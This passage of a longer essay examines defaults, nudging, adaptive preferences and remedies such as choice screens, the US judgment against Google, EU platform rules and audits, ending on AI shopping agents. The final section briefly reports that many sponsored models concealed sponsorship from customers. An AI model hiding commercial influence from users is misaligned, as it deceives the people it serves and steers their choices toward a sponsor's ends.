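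The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends nudging on the grounds that influence is unavoidable. "It is pointless to object to choice architecture or nudging as such," he writes in *The Ethics of Nudging* (2014), since governments, companies and even the weather nudge people. He repeats the argument in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 1* (2025) and warns that abstractions such as autonomy, dignity and manipulation cause confusion until they are applied to a concrete practice. Elsewhere, he argues that nudges preserve freedom of choice and are generally transparent. He accepts objections to particular nudges, for example when the designer has illicit ends. But he argues in *Manipulation-Free Nudging, 2* (2025) that a convincing objection is less likely if the ends are legitimate and the nudge is fully transparent and open to public scrutiny.

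This defence leaves recommenders open to several criticisms. A shop has to list some kettle first, but it doesn't have to be the one with the highest profit margin. The public can't scrutinise a ranking formula that a company keeps secret. A nudge by definition forbids nothing, so hiding a product hardly counts as one unless shoppers can easily find it another way.

### Four tests on three cases

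Suppose an employer enrols new staff in a pension fund unless they refuse, a shop ranks its own brand of kettle first, and another shop removes a rival's kettle from its search results without saying so. Four common tests for wrongful influence give different results for these cases.

| Test | Pension fund preselected | Own brand ranked first | Rival removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the influence hidden from her? | Mostly not | Partly | Yes |
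| Does it bypass her deliberation? | Often | Partly | Hardly |
| Does it conflict with her interests? | For some people | Depends on the brand | Depends on the substitutes |
| Would she reject it if she learned how it worked? | Probably not | Unclear | Probably |

**Hiddenness.** According to *Recommended Selves* (2026), the philosophers Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum see manipulation as hidden influence that exploits people's vulnerabilities to steer them towards the manipulator's ends. Someone who knows about an attempt to influence her can weigh it like any other fact, but if she doesn't know, she may act on someone else's reasons while believing they are her own.

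Removing the rival fares worst on this test, but influence passes if it is open. If the shop announced at the top of the page that it had removed all rival kettles, it would no longer be manipulating her, but she would still have just as few kettles to choose from. Openness may not weaken the influence much either. Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, reviewed 61 studies and found that transparent defaults were about as effective as others. The test can also seem too strict, because an employer that secretly relied on inertia to help its staff save would count as manipulating them even if they were all grateful when they retired.

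**Deliberation.** The pension default does worse by this test, because it works partly on people who never think about it. But if employees had to opt in, those same people would end up without a pension, also without thinking about it. Removing a rival product does surprisingly well. A shopper may still spend an hour carefully comparing the kettles that remain, so the shop has limited what she can deliberate about without interfering with how she does it. If real deliberation required all the relevant options, any page with room for only ten kettles would bypass deliberation about the eleventh.

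If we judge influence only by how it affects people's interests, we may approve of influence with selfish motives. Even if Amazon ranked its own brands highly only for profit, shoppers could be slightly better off for it, as the simulation by Farronato and colleagues suggested. Removing a rival product that has many close substitutes may also do a shopper little harm, though she might still resent it.

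The same default can also help some people and harm others. Lemken gives the example of German households, which have a preset basic energy supplier until they sign another contract. A greener preset contract might improve overall welfare but leave some households with a more expensive contract that doesn't reflect their environmental preferences.

**Endorsement.** People have preferences about their own preferences, which philosophers call second-order desires or meta-preferences. For example, a man may enjoy outrage videos but wish he didn't, and a woman may ask a music service to teach her to like jazz. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a recommender should learn these meta-preferences, because users often consent to having their preferences changed and a ban on all change would ignore that consent.

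Clicks are a poor guide to such wishes. *Recommended Selves* points out that someone may watch a video only because it is eye-catching, not because they prefer it to the alternative, and that we can't tell which from behaviour alone. It draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that inferring preferences takes more than the "mere observation of actual choices" and that introspection and discussion can help.

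Even asking people whether they approve of the influence may not settle whether it was wrong, because it may also have changed their standards. Bob, the imaginary user in Carroll and colleagues' paper, would be grateful for conspiracy theories once he believed them. Lemken raises a similar problem with public support for defaults. If people come to prefer what they have long had by default, a default can gain legitimacy simply by staying in place. Asking people beforehand avoids this problem, but someone who has never heard an opera is badly placed to decide whether she should learn to like it.

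None of the tests is enough alone, but they can be used together. The case against an influence is strongest when the influence is hidden, benefits the operator at the person's expense, and is something she would have rejected both before and after it affected her. A shop that removes a better, cheaper kettle to protect its margin probably meets all three conditions, while an employer that openly enrols its staff in a cheap pension fund probably meets none.

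### Wants that shrink to fit the menu

The philosopher Jon Elster's essay *Sour grapes* (published online in 2010) explains why the shop can't defend itself just by saying that its customers are satisfied. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour, which Elster calls adaptive preference formation. The fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them, so his lack of interest can't justify keeping them from him. Yet if satisfying wants were all that mattered, he would lose nothing when someone kept them from him, because he doesn't want them.

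Suppose a shop stops showing quiet kettles. Three years later, a customer says in a survey that she is happy with her kettle and doesn't mind the noise. She may never have cared about noise. She may wrongly believe that all kettles are loud, in which case hearing a quiet one would correct her. Or she may have once wanted a quiet kettle and stopped wanting one because she never saw any. Her answer would be the same in each case, but only the last would be an adaptive preference.

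The groups in the Amazon experiment were similarly satisfied, but this can't settle whether hiding products is acceptable. The people who couldn't see Amazon's brands probably found good substitutes, though they would also have been satisfied if they had come to want less.

Some adaptation is sensible. A runner with a bad knee may learn to love swimming, and it would be odd to tell her she doesn't really like it. We could distinguish her from the fox by asking whether she knew what she was doing, since she may have set out to change her tastes while his changed without his noticing. Or we could ask whether she approves of her new preference on reflection. These are versions of the hiddenness and endorsement tests, and they have the same weaknesses here.

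### Judging welfare when the frame changes the choice

Economists usually infer what is good for people from what they choose. This doesn't work if the choice depends on the frame, meaning a feature of the presentation, such as the default, that doesn't change what the options are worth. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) give the example of an internet company that wants to use its customers' data for advertising. If 40 percent of customers allow this when they have to opt in, and 65 percent when they have to opt out, a majority appears to be against it under the first policy and for it under the second.

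Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a cautious rule that one option counts as better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. To separate the option from its frame, they suggest asking whether a feature would keep its meaning if someone else chose for her. If a friend bought her a kettle, its colour would matter just as much, but whether the page had preselected it for her would not.

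Suppose 40 of every 100 customers would share their data whichever option is the default, 35 would refuse either way, and 25 would go along with the default. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, sharing is better for the 40 and refusing is better for the 35, but the rule gives no answer for the other 25. They accept this ambiguity rather than overrule people's choices, though they allow an analyst to disregard choices made in situations that confuse or manipulate people. The analyst then needs a test for manipulation, and the usual ones give conflicting answers.

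The rule also requires that the person has chosen between the options being compared. If a shop never shows a customer the rival's kettle, her purchases there cannot be evidence that she is better off with the shop's own.

#### Learning from people who reject the default

Bernheim and Rangel's rule is hard to apply when researchers see each person under only one policy. Goldin and Reck get around this by looking at people who reject the default. Anyone who shares her data when she has to opt in presumably wants to, and anyone who refuses when she has to opt out presumably doesn't. Among people whose choice doesn't depend on the default, the share who prefer to share their data is therefore

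$$\frac{Y_0}{Y_0+(1-Y_1)}=\frac{0.40}{0.40+0.35}\approx 53\%$$

where *Y*₀ is the share who agree under opt-in and *Y*₁ the share who agree under opt-out. Among all customers, the figure could be anywhere from 40 percent, if none of the 25 who follow the default want to share, to 65 percent, if all of them do.

Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American health care and insurance firm, where 49.1 percent of employees joined the pension plan when they had to opt in and 85.9 percent when they had to opt out. About 63 percent of employees would have made the same choice either way, and 78 percent of those preferred to join. To estimate what the rest wanted, Goldin and Reck first assumed that they had the same preferences as colleagues of similar income, age, sex and race whose choice did not depend on the default. Under that assumption, 75 percent of all employees preferred to join.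 The estimate was 69 percent under a different model, in which people follow the default when they have little at stake.

The opt-out default therefore probably suited most employees, but not all. In every group of employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most of those unaffected by the default preferred to stay out of the plan. They may have had a good reason, since the employer's contributions became theirs only after two years, and groups whose members tended to leave sooner were also less keen to join.

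These estimates rely on strong assumptions. One is that no employee would reject the preselected option under both policies. Without it, the data show only that at least 35 percent of employees wanted to join. Another is that people who choose the same thing under both policies want what they choose. An employee who always puts off saving would break this assumption, because the method would record her delay as a preference.

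#### When the default changes the preference

The most important assumption here is that the default doesn't change what people want. Suppose it does, and the 25 customers who follow it come to sincerely prefer whatever they were given. Then 40 percent of customers want to share their data under opt-in, and 65 percent want to under opt-out. Everyone gets what she wants under either policy, so we can't tell which is better by checking whether preferences are satisfied. Someone has to decide which preferences count, just as researchers do when they pick a baseline for "safe" preference shifts.

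Even when preferences stay fixed, the best default depends on why people accept it. In *Optimal defaults with normative ambiguity*, Goldin and Reck study a designer who can't tell whether people keep a default because they prefer it or by mistake. Depending on the reason, the best policy may be to set a default that few people need to change, or to push people into choosing for themselves.

Bernheim (2020) finds that setting defaults by some form of minimising opt-outs is approximately best when the designer and the choosers agree about the value of the options. Such agreement is plausible when an employer wants its staff to save a sensible amount. It is much less plausible when a shop earns more if customers buy its own brand, so the shop can't defend its default just by showing that few people reject it.

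### What people infer from an accepted default

Ordinary people seem to understand that accepting a default reveals less about a person's preferences than rejecting one. *When Default Options Explain Away Preferences* (Liu, McKenzie and Schachner, 2025) describes earlier studies in which people thought that organ donors cared more about donation in countries where they had to opt in, and that a diner who ordered salad cared more about healthy eating if the default side dish was fries.

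Liu and colleagues tested whether people treat accepting a default as weaker evidence of preference only when the default offers another explanation for the choice. They showed 120 American adults illustrated stories about children choosing between broccoli and chocolate. A star marked the snack that the children's parents had picked. Participants rated how strongly each child preferred the chosen snack, from 1 (likes broccoli a lot more) to 4 (likes chocolate a lot more).

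| The child's choice | Average judgement when parents had picked the same snack | Average judgement when parents had picked the other snack |
|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 2.05 | 1.43 |
| Chocolate | 3.87 | 3.84 |

Participants thought that a child who took broccoli against the parents' suggestion liked it much more than a child who took it when the parents had suggested it. With chocolate, the suggestion made no difference, presumably because a child's choice of chocolate is easy to explain without it. The judgements about chocolate were close to the top of the scale, which could have hidden a difference, but a second experiment with a finer scale found the same pattern.

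The star was more like a recommendation than a default, since each child still had to pick a snack. Children aged seven and eight showed the opposite pattern, and the researchers are still investigating why. The adults' reasoning nonetheless resembles Goldin and Reck's. In the data-sharing example, 65 of every 100 customers agree under the opt-out policy, but only 40 of them would have opted in. So only about 62 percent of the customers who accept the default (40/65) have a preference for sharing that doesn't depend on it.

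A default can also reduce the credit people get for a good choice. Lemken cites research in which people seemed less intrinsically motivated to give to charity if a default had influenced their donation, and points out that people's choices contribute to their sense of who they are. A charity that preselects a generous donation may raise more money but make the gift weaker evidence of the donor's character.

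## Which remedies work?

A shopper may keep a default because she never thinks about it, or because she wrongly believes the alternatives are worse. Asking her to choose can help in the first case. In the second, she will probably pick the default again until she has tried something else. A remedy therefore has to match the reason for the choice. Regulators' longest experience is with defaults, mostly for browsers and search engines.

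### Asking people to choose

A choice screen makes people pick from a list instead of accepting what came with their device. In 2010, European regulators made Microsoft show one for internet browsers. A technical error kept it off one version of Windows for 14 months, affecting about 15 million users, and Microsoft was fined 561 million euros. *The Magical Number 2 Minus Two* (Vasquez Duque, 2026) argues that competition authorities assumed for over ten years that the browser choice screen had been effective. They used the same remedy for Android phones in 2020 and then gave it a leading role in the EU's Digital Markets Act.

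*Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) measures how Google's market share changed after regulators intervened in its defaults. The share fell by less than 1 percentage point in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), but by more than 10 points in Russia and Turkey.

Part of the difference comes from how many people each intervention reached. Decarolis and colleagues describe Google's first European screen, from 2019, which appeared when people opened its app shop after an update. It let them add search engines and browsers to those already on the phone, so nobody had to give up Google. A later screen asked people to choose a default, but only on new Android devices. If a screen reaches a tenth of users and 5 percent of them leave Google as a result, Google's share falls by only half a percentage point. Local conditions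 also matter. Russia, for example, already had a popular search engine of its own, Yandex.

Limited reach is not the whole explanation. In an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, every Google user in one group had to choose a search engine, and only 1.2 percent switched to Bing. Vasquez Duque knows of only two studies that measured the effects of the Microsoft and Android choice screens, and says people have misread the Android study as proof that such screens can greatly reduce a dominant firm's share.

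### Letting people try something else first

Allcott and colleagues used their model of search-engine choice to simulate several remedies for desktop search in the United States.

| Simulated change | Effect on market share | Effect on consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Choice screen when people install Chrome | Bing gains 1.3 points | Small gain |
| Bing as the default in every browser | Bing gains 39 points | Loss of $73 per person a year |
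| Bing as the default, followed by a choice screen | Google loses 15 points | Almost none |
| Bing gets Google's data on searches and clicks | Almost none | Almost none |
| No switching costs, inattention or mistaken beliefs | Bing rises from 11 to 24 percent | Gain of $6 per person a year |

In the model, a choice screen makes everyone pay attention and removes the cost of switching, but it does not change what people believe about Bing. Most Google users would therefore choose Google again.

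Making Bing the default has a large effect because inattentive people keep whatever they have. Many of them strongly prefer Google, which accounts for much of the $73 loss. A delayed choice screen gives people time to learn what Bing is like, then prompts the inattentive ones to choose. Among the remedies in the table that a regulator could order, only this one greatly changes market shares without leaving users worse off.

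The researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks and then had them choose a search engine, which is close to a test of a delayed choice screen. But people could refuse the offer, whereas a regulator would impose the trial on everyone.

The simulated figures have been fairly stable across versions. An earlier version, summarised in ProMarket, put Google's loss from a delayed screen at 17 points and the cost of making Bing the default at about $71. But the simulations cover only desktop computers, and switching may be harder on phones. The model also leaves out some possible benefits of competition, such as stronger incentives to invest.

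*The Counterintuitive Economics of Default Positions* finds, in a theoretical analysis, that choice screens benefit consumers in the short run but deprive the weaker firm of the users it needs to improve. It also finds that reserving some defaults for the weaker firm reduces competition, which raises both firms' profits and harms consumers. The first result depends on how much a search engine improves with more users. Allcott and colleagues estimate that Bing would improve only slightly with Google's data, which weakens the objection to choice screens in Bing's case but not necessarily for a much smaller rival.

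### The judgment against Google

Google has been spending about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on browsers and phones. In August 2024, the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. The court's *Final Judgment* (2025), issued that December, still allows Google to pay for default positions but limits each deal to one year. Google cannot make payment for one browser or device depend on being the default on another, or require a phone maker to leave out rivals. The remedies run for six years, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*.

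MediaPost's *Google AI Created Unknowns In Judge's Search Remedies* reported that the judge refused to ban the payments altogether, partly because a ban could harm recipients such as Apple. But he was prepared to reconsider a ban if competition did not recover, according to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*. He also declined to make Google sell Chrome.

The one-year limit gives rivals more chances to bid, but Google can keep outbidding them. The theoretical analysis of default positions finds that bidding usually favours the better-quality incumbent and can leave consumers with more advertisements and data collection. If Google wins every year, its users will still have no reason to try anything else.

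The judgment also requires Google to give approved competitors some of its search index and user data at marginal cost. It must supply them with search results too, for up to 40 percent of their US queries in the first year and a declining share after that. Allcott and colleagues estimate that with Google's data, the rate at which people click on Bing's results would rise from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. They found a logarithmic relationship, which we can write as

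$$\text{click rate}=a+b\log_2 N$$

where *N* is the number of queries a search engine has learned from and *b* is the gain from each doubling. Suppose Google's data would give Bing eight times as much as it has now. That is three doublings, each worth about 0.43 points. A newcomer with a sixty-fourth of Bing's data starts six doublings further back, so access to the same data would raise its click rate by about 3.9 points. This stretches an estimate from Bing to a very different company, but it suggests that data sharing could help small rivals more than the simulation implies. Better results may still attract few users, since reversing the order of Bing's results in the experiment drove few people away.

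Banning payments for default status would also have uncertain effects. A browser maker could keep Google as the default without being paid, because most of its customers prefer it, and users would notice no difference. If it switched to Bing, the simulations predict a big change in market share and a large loss to users unless a choice screen followed. In ProMarket, the researchers suggested combining the ban with a delayed choice screen.

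The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed notice of appeal that day, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Google has also appealed. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported in May that Google did not yet have to share any data, because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which companies qualified.

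The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026), filed on 21 October, argues that the judge never properly determined whether a payment ban was necessary. The states say that without one, Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) also argues that the remedies are too weak. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which has filed briefs supporting the government.

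The DOJ and Google both asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. As of early December 2026, the one-year limit is therefore in force and a payment ban is still undecided.

### Banning favouritism in rankings

The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts how gatekeepers, very large platforms that the European Commission has designated, rank products and services. Article 6 forbids them to rank their own more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and requires the conditions for ranking to be transparent and fair.

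To enforce the ban, a regulator has to decide which products are similar. When researchers compared Amazon's own brands only with similar products, the brands had a smaller advantage in search results. Farronato and colleagues later also accounted for an estimate of how much shoppers valued each product for reasons the data did not capture, and Amazon's brands still seemed to rank higher than they should.

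Removing that advantage may not help shoppers. In the researchers' simulation, moving the brands down by either one place or seven slightly lowered consumer surplus. A ranking could therefore break the rule without making shoppers worse off on average.

But the simulation covers only the short run, so it doesn't count the kettles that other companies never develop because they expect Amazon to rank them badly. If the ban is meant to protect those companies, its effect on today's shoppers doesn't fully show whether it works. The ban covers only the gatekeeper's own products, so it doesn't directly stop a shop from ranking another company's kettle first in return for payment.

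### Making a choice of feed last

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives users more control over recommendations. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions. If a platform offers several kinds of feed, users must be able to switch between them directly and easily. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one option without profiling, which is the use of personal data to predict what someone will like. Article 25 prohibits what are often called dark patterns, designs that manipulate people or make it harder for them to choose freely.

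Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, but they returned people to the profiled feed when they reopened the app or moved to another section. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued their owner, Meta, in September 2025, and the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court found that making people choose repeatedly caused "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy. It ordered Meta to keep Dutch users' choices until they changed them, and to make the option easy to find.

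The court gave Meta two weeks to make the changes and set a penalty of 100,000 euros for each day of delay, up to 5 million euros. Meta said the changes would take at least six to twelve months. The appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year, and Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4 percent of users waited longer.

By the appeal hearing, Meta had dropped its challenge to the finding that it had broken the law, but said it would contest the point in separate proceedings. On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to 10 million euros. Under the old limit, penalties would have stopped accumulating after 50 days, which the judges considered too weak an incentive. They rejected Bits of Freedom's request for a limit of 100 million euros and its complaint that a small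 downward arrow was too obscure a way to reach the other feed on Instagram.

Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported in August that Meta now seemed to be complying with all the orders. The orders protect only users in the Netherlands, and by late July the European Commission had not explained how platforms elsewhere should meet Article 27's requirement for easy switching.

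The ruling fixes a flaw, because when a user's choice resets, the default applies again. But it helps only people who make the choice, and Fabbri asks whether many will. In August 2025, the Commission invited bids for research into how often people use such controls.

In the experiment on X, people who turned off the feed algorithm kept following much the same accounts, which suggests another limit. A chronological feed that stays on may therefore help new users most, because they can choose it before an algorithm has influenced whom they follow.

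### Telling people about a default

Disclosure tells people about a default but leaves it in place. Two preregistered experiments and three pilot studies, with 2,177 people in total, tested this remedy. The defaults in the main experiments encouraged helpful acts with real consequences. In one of the pilots, people decided whether to take an extra survey without pay. Some people learned about the default before they chose, and others only afterwards.

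Telling people about the default beforehand did not measurably weaken its influence, and it had no effect on whether they chose to help in a later decision without a default. People who found out afterwards thought worse of the person who had set the default, while those told beforehand thought no worse of that person than people who were told nothing.

In one pilot study of a hypothetical choice, people thought better of the designer if a short notice disclosed the default and explained its purpose. Longer notices, which also said that the designer did not want to manipulate anyone or that the default would benefit the person choosing, were barely better than no notice. In another pilot, the default for a small donation to charity was tailored to each person's values. Disclosing the tailoring had no clear effect on opinions of the designer, but the researchers found problems with the study's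 method.

A shop therefore has a good reason to tell customers about a default early if it expects them to learn about it eventually. It will probably lose few sales, which also means that the disclosure does little to protect customers. However, people may have accepted these defaults because they were happy to help, and they might resist more if they learned that a shop had preselected an expensive warranty to raise its profits.

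"Sponsored" labels in chatbots also changed choices little. Disclosure worked better in the British chatbot experiment, where people could read the chatbot's instructions. Telling people "we preselected this option because we earn more from it" might work better than telling them only that it was preselected, but these experiments did not test that.

### Finding what is missing

Neither a choice screen nor a label helps with a product that isn't there, unless someone first discovers that it is missing. An auditor can look for gaps by running many searches and recording what appears. If a fair system would show a particular kettle in a share *p* of searches, the chance that *n* independent searches all miss it is

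$$(1-p)^n$$

If a kettle has a 5 percent chance (*p*) of appearing in each search, the chance that it never appears in 100 searches is only about 0.6 percent, so its absence is probably not due to chance. The auditor has to estimate *p* from similar kettles. Personalised results make the calculation less reliable, because searches from the same account are not independent.

Researchers can collect such records without the operator's help, as they did with the browser extension in the Amazon experiment. But Farronato and colleagues warn that simple comparisons can make a ranking look biased when it partly reflects quality the auditor cannot see. An audit for omissions could mislead in the same way if shoppers had good reasons to avoid the missing kettle.

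Bits of Freedom found it hard to check from outside whether Meta was obeying a court order, even though it knew exactly what to look for. Meta introduced the changes in stages and regularly showed different versions of the same screen to different groups. When testers saw an unexpected design, they could not tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a failure to comply. An auditor looking for products missing from recommendations would have the same problem, with no court order to check against.

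Access to the operator's records would settle some of these questions. For example, a complete log could show whether the system left a kettle out of its recommendations because of a missing keyword, a commercial rule or a low score. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for independent audits every year and to give approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks.

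A shop could also tell people what it had left out, for example that it hid 14 kettles because they ship from another company's warehouse. The evidence that this would work is indirect. People in the school-merger and Taobao experiments responded to what they had missed, but they saw the missing material itself. A notice that requires an extra tap to see the hidden items might have much less effect, since many people overlook even the advertising labels in front of them. A shop could test this by showing the notice to a random half of its customers and counting how many of them looked at the hidden kettles and bought one.

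### Chatbots and AI agents

The US judgment against Google already covers some AI products. The one-year limit applies to the Gemini app, according to *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*, and Google cannot pay a phone maker to leave out rival assistants. Companies that build AI products can use Google's data if they qualify as competitors. In its appeal, Google is challenging the inclusion of AI products.

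These rules affect which assistant a person gets but not what it recommends. The judgment may also not cover searches by agents, because it requires Google to supply results only for queries from human users and excludes "synthetic queries". If a shopper asks an agent for a quiet kettle and the agent runs 20 searches, it is unclear whether those searches count as queries from a human user.

In Europe, the Digital Markets Act's definition of ranking includes the prominence that virtual assistants give to products, even when they present only one. This definition fits shopping assistants well, but the Act's ban on favouritism applies only to services that the Commission has designated. The Digital Services Act's rules on feeds fit less well. They apply to recommender systems on online platforms, and the profiling rule also applies to very large search engines. An assistant built into a large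 shop is therefore easier to bring under these rules than a separate chatbot that answers each user privately.

Recommendations without profiling may also be less useful from an agent than from a feed. A chronological feed still reflects the accounts a person has chosen to follow, but an agent with no information about its owner, like the generic ones that Matz and colleagues tested, can base its recommendations on little except what most people like. Letting the owner see and correct the agent's profile of her may be more useful.

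As with a search engine, people have to use an assistant to find out how good it is, so a choice screen on a new phone might favour whichever assistant they already know. Showing the screen later might work better. We cannot estimate how much better from the search experiment, because an assistant that has stored someone's tastes and payment details may be harder to leave than Google.

Omissions could be easier to audit when an agent does the shopping, because the software that runs it can record every product it found and rejected. The agent's explanation would not be enough, since many of the models with sponsors concealed the sponsorship from customers. Few users would read the full record, but a regulator could compare thousands of records to see whether agents kept rejecting the same seller.
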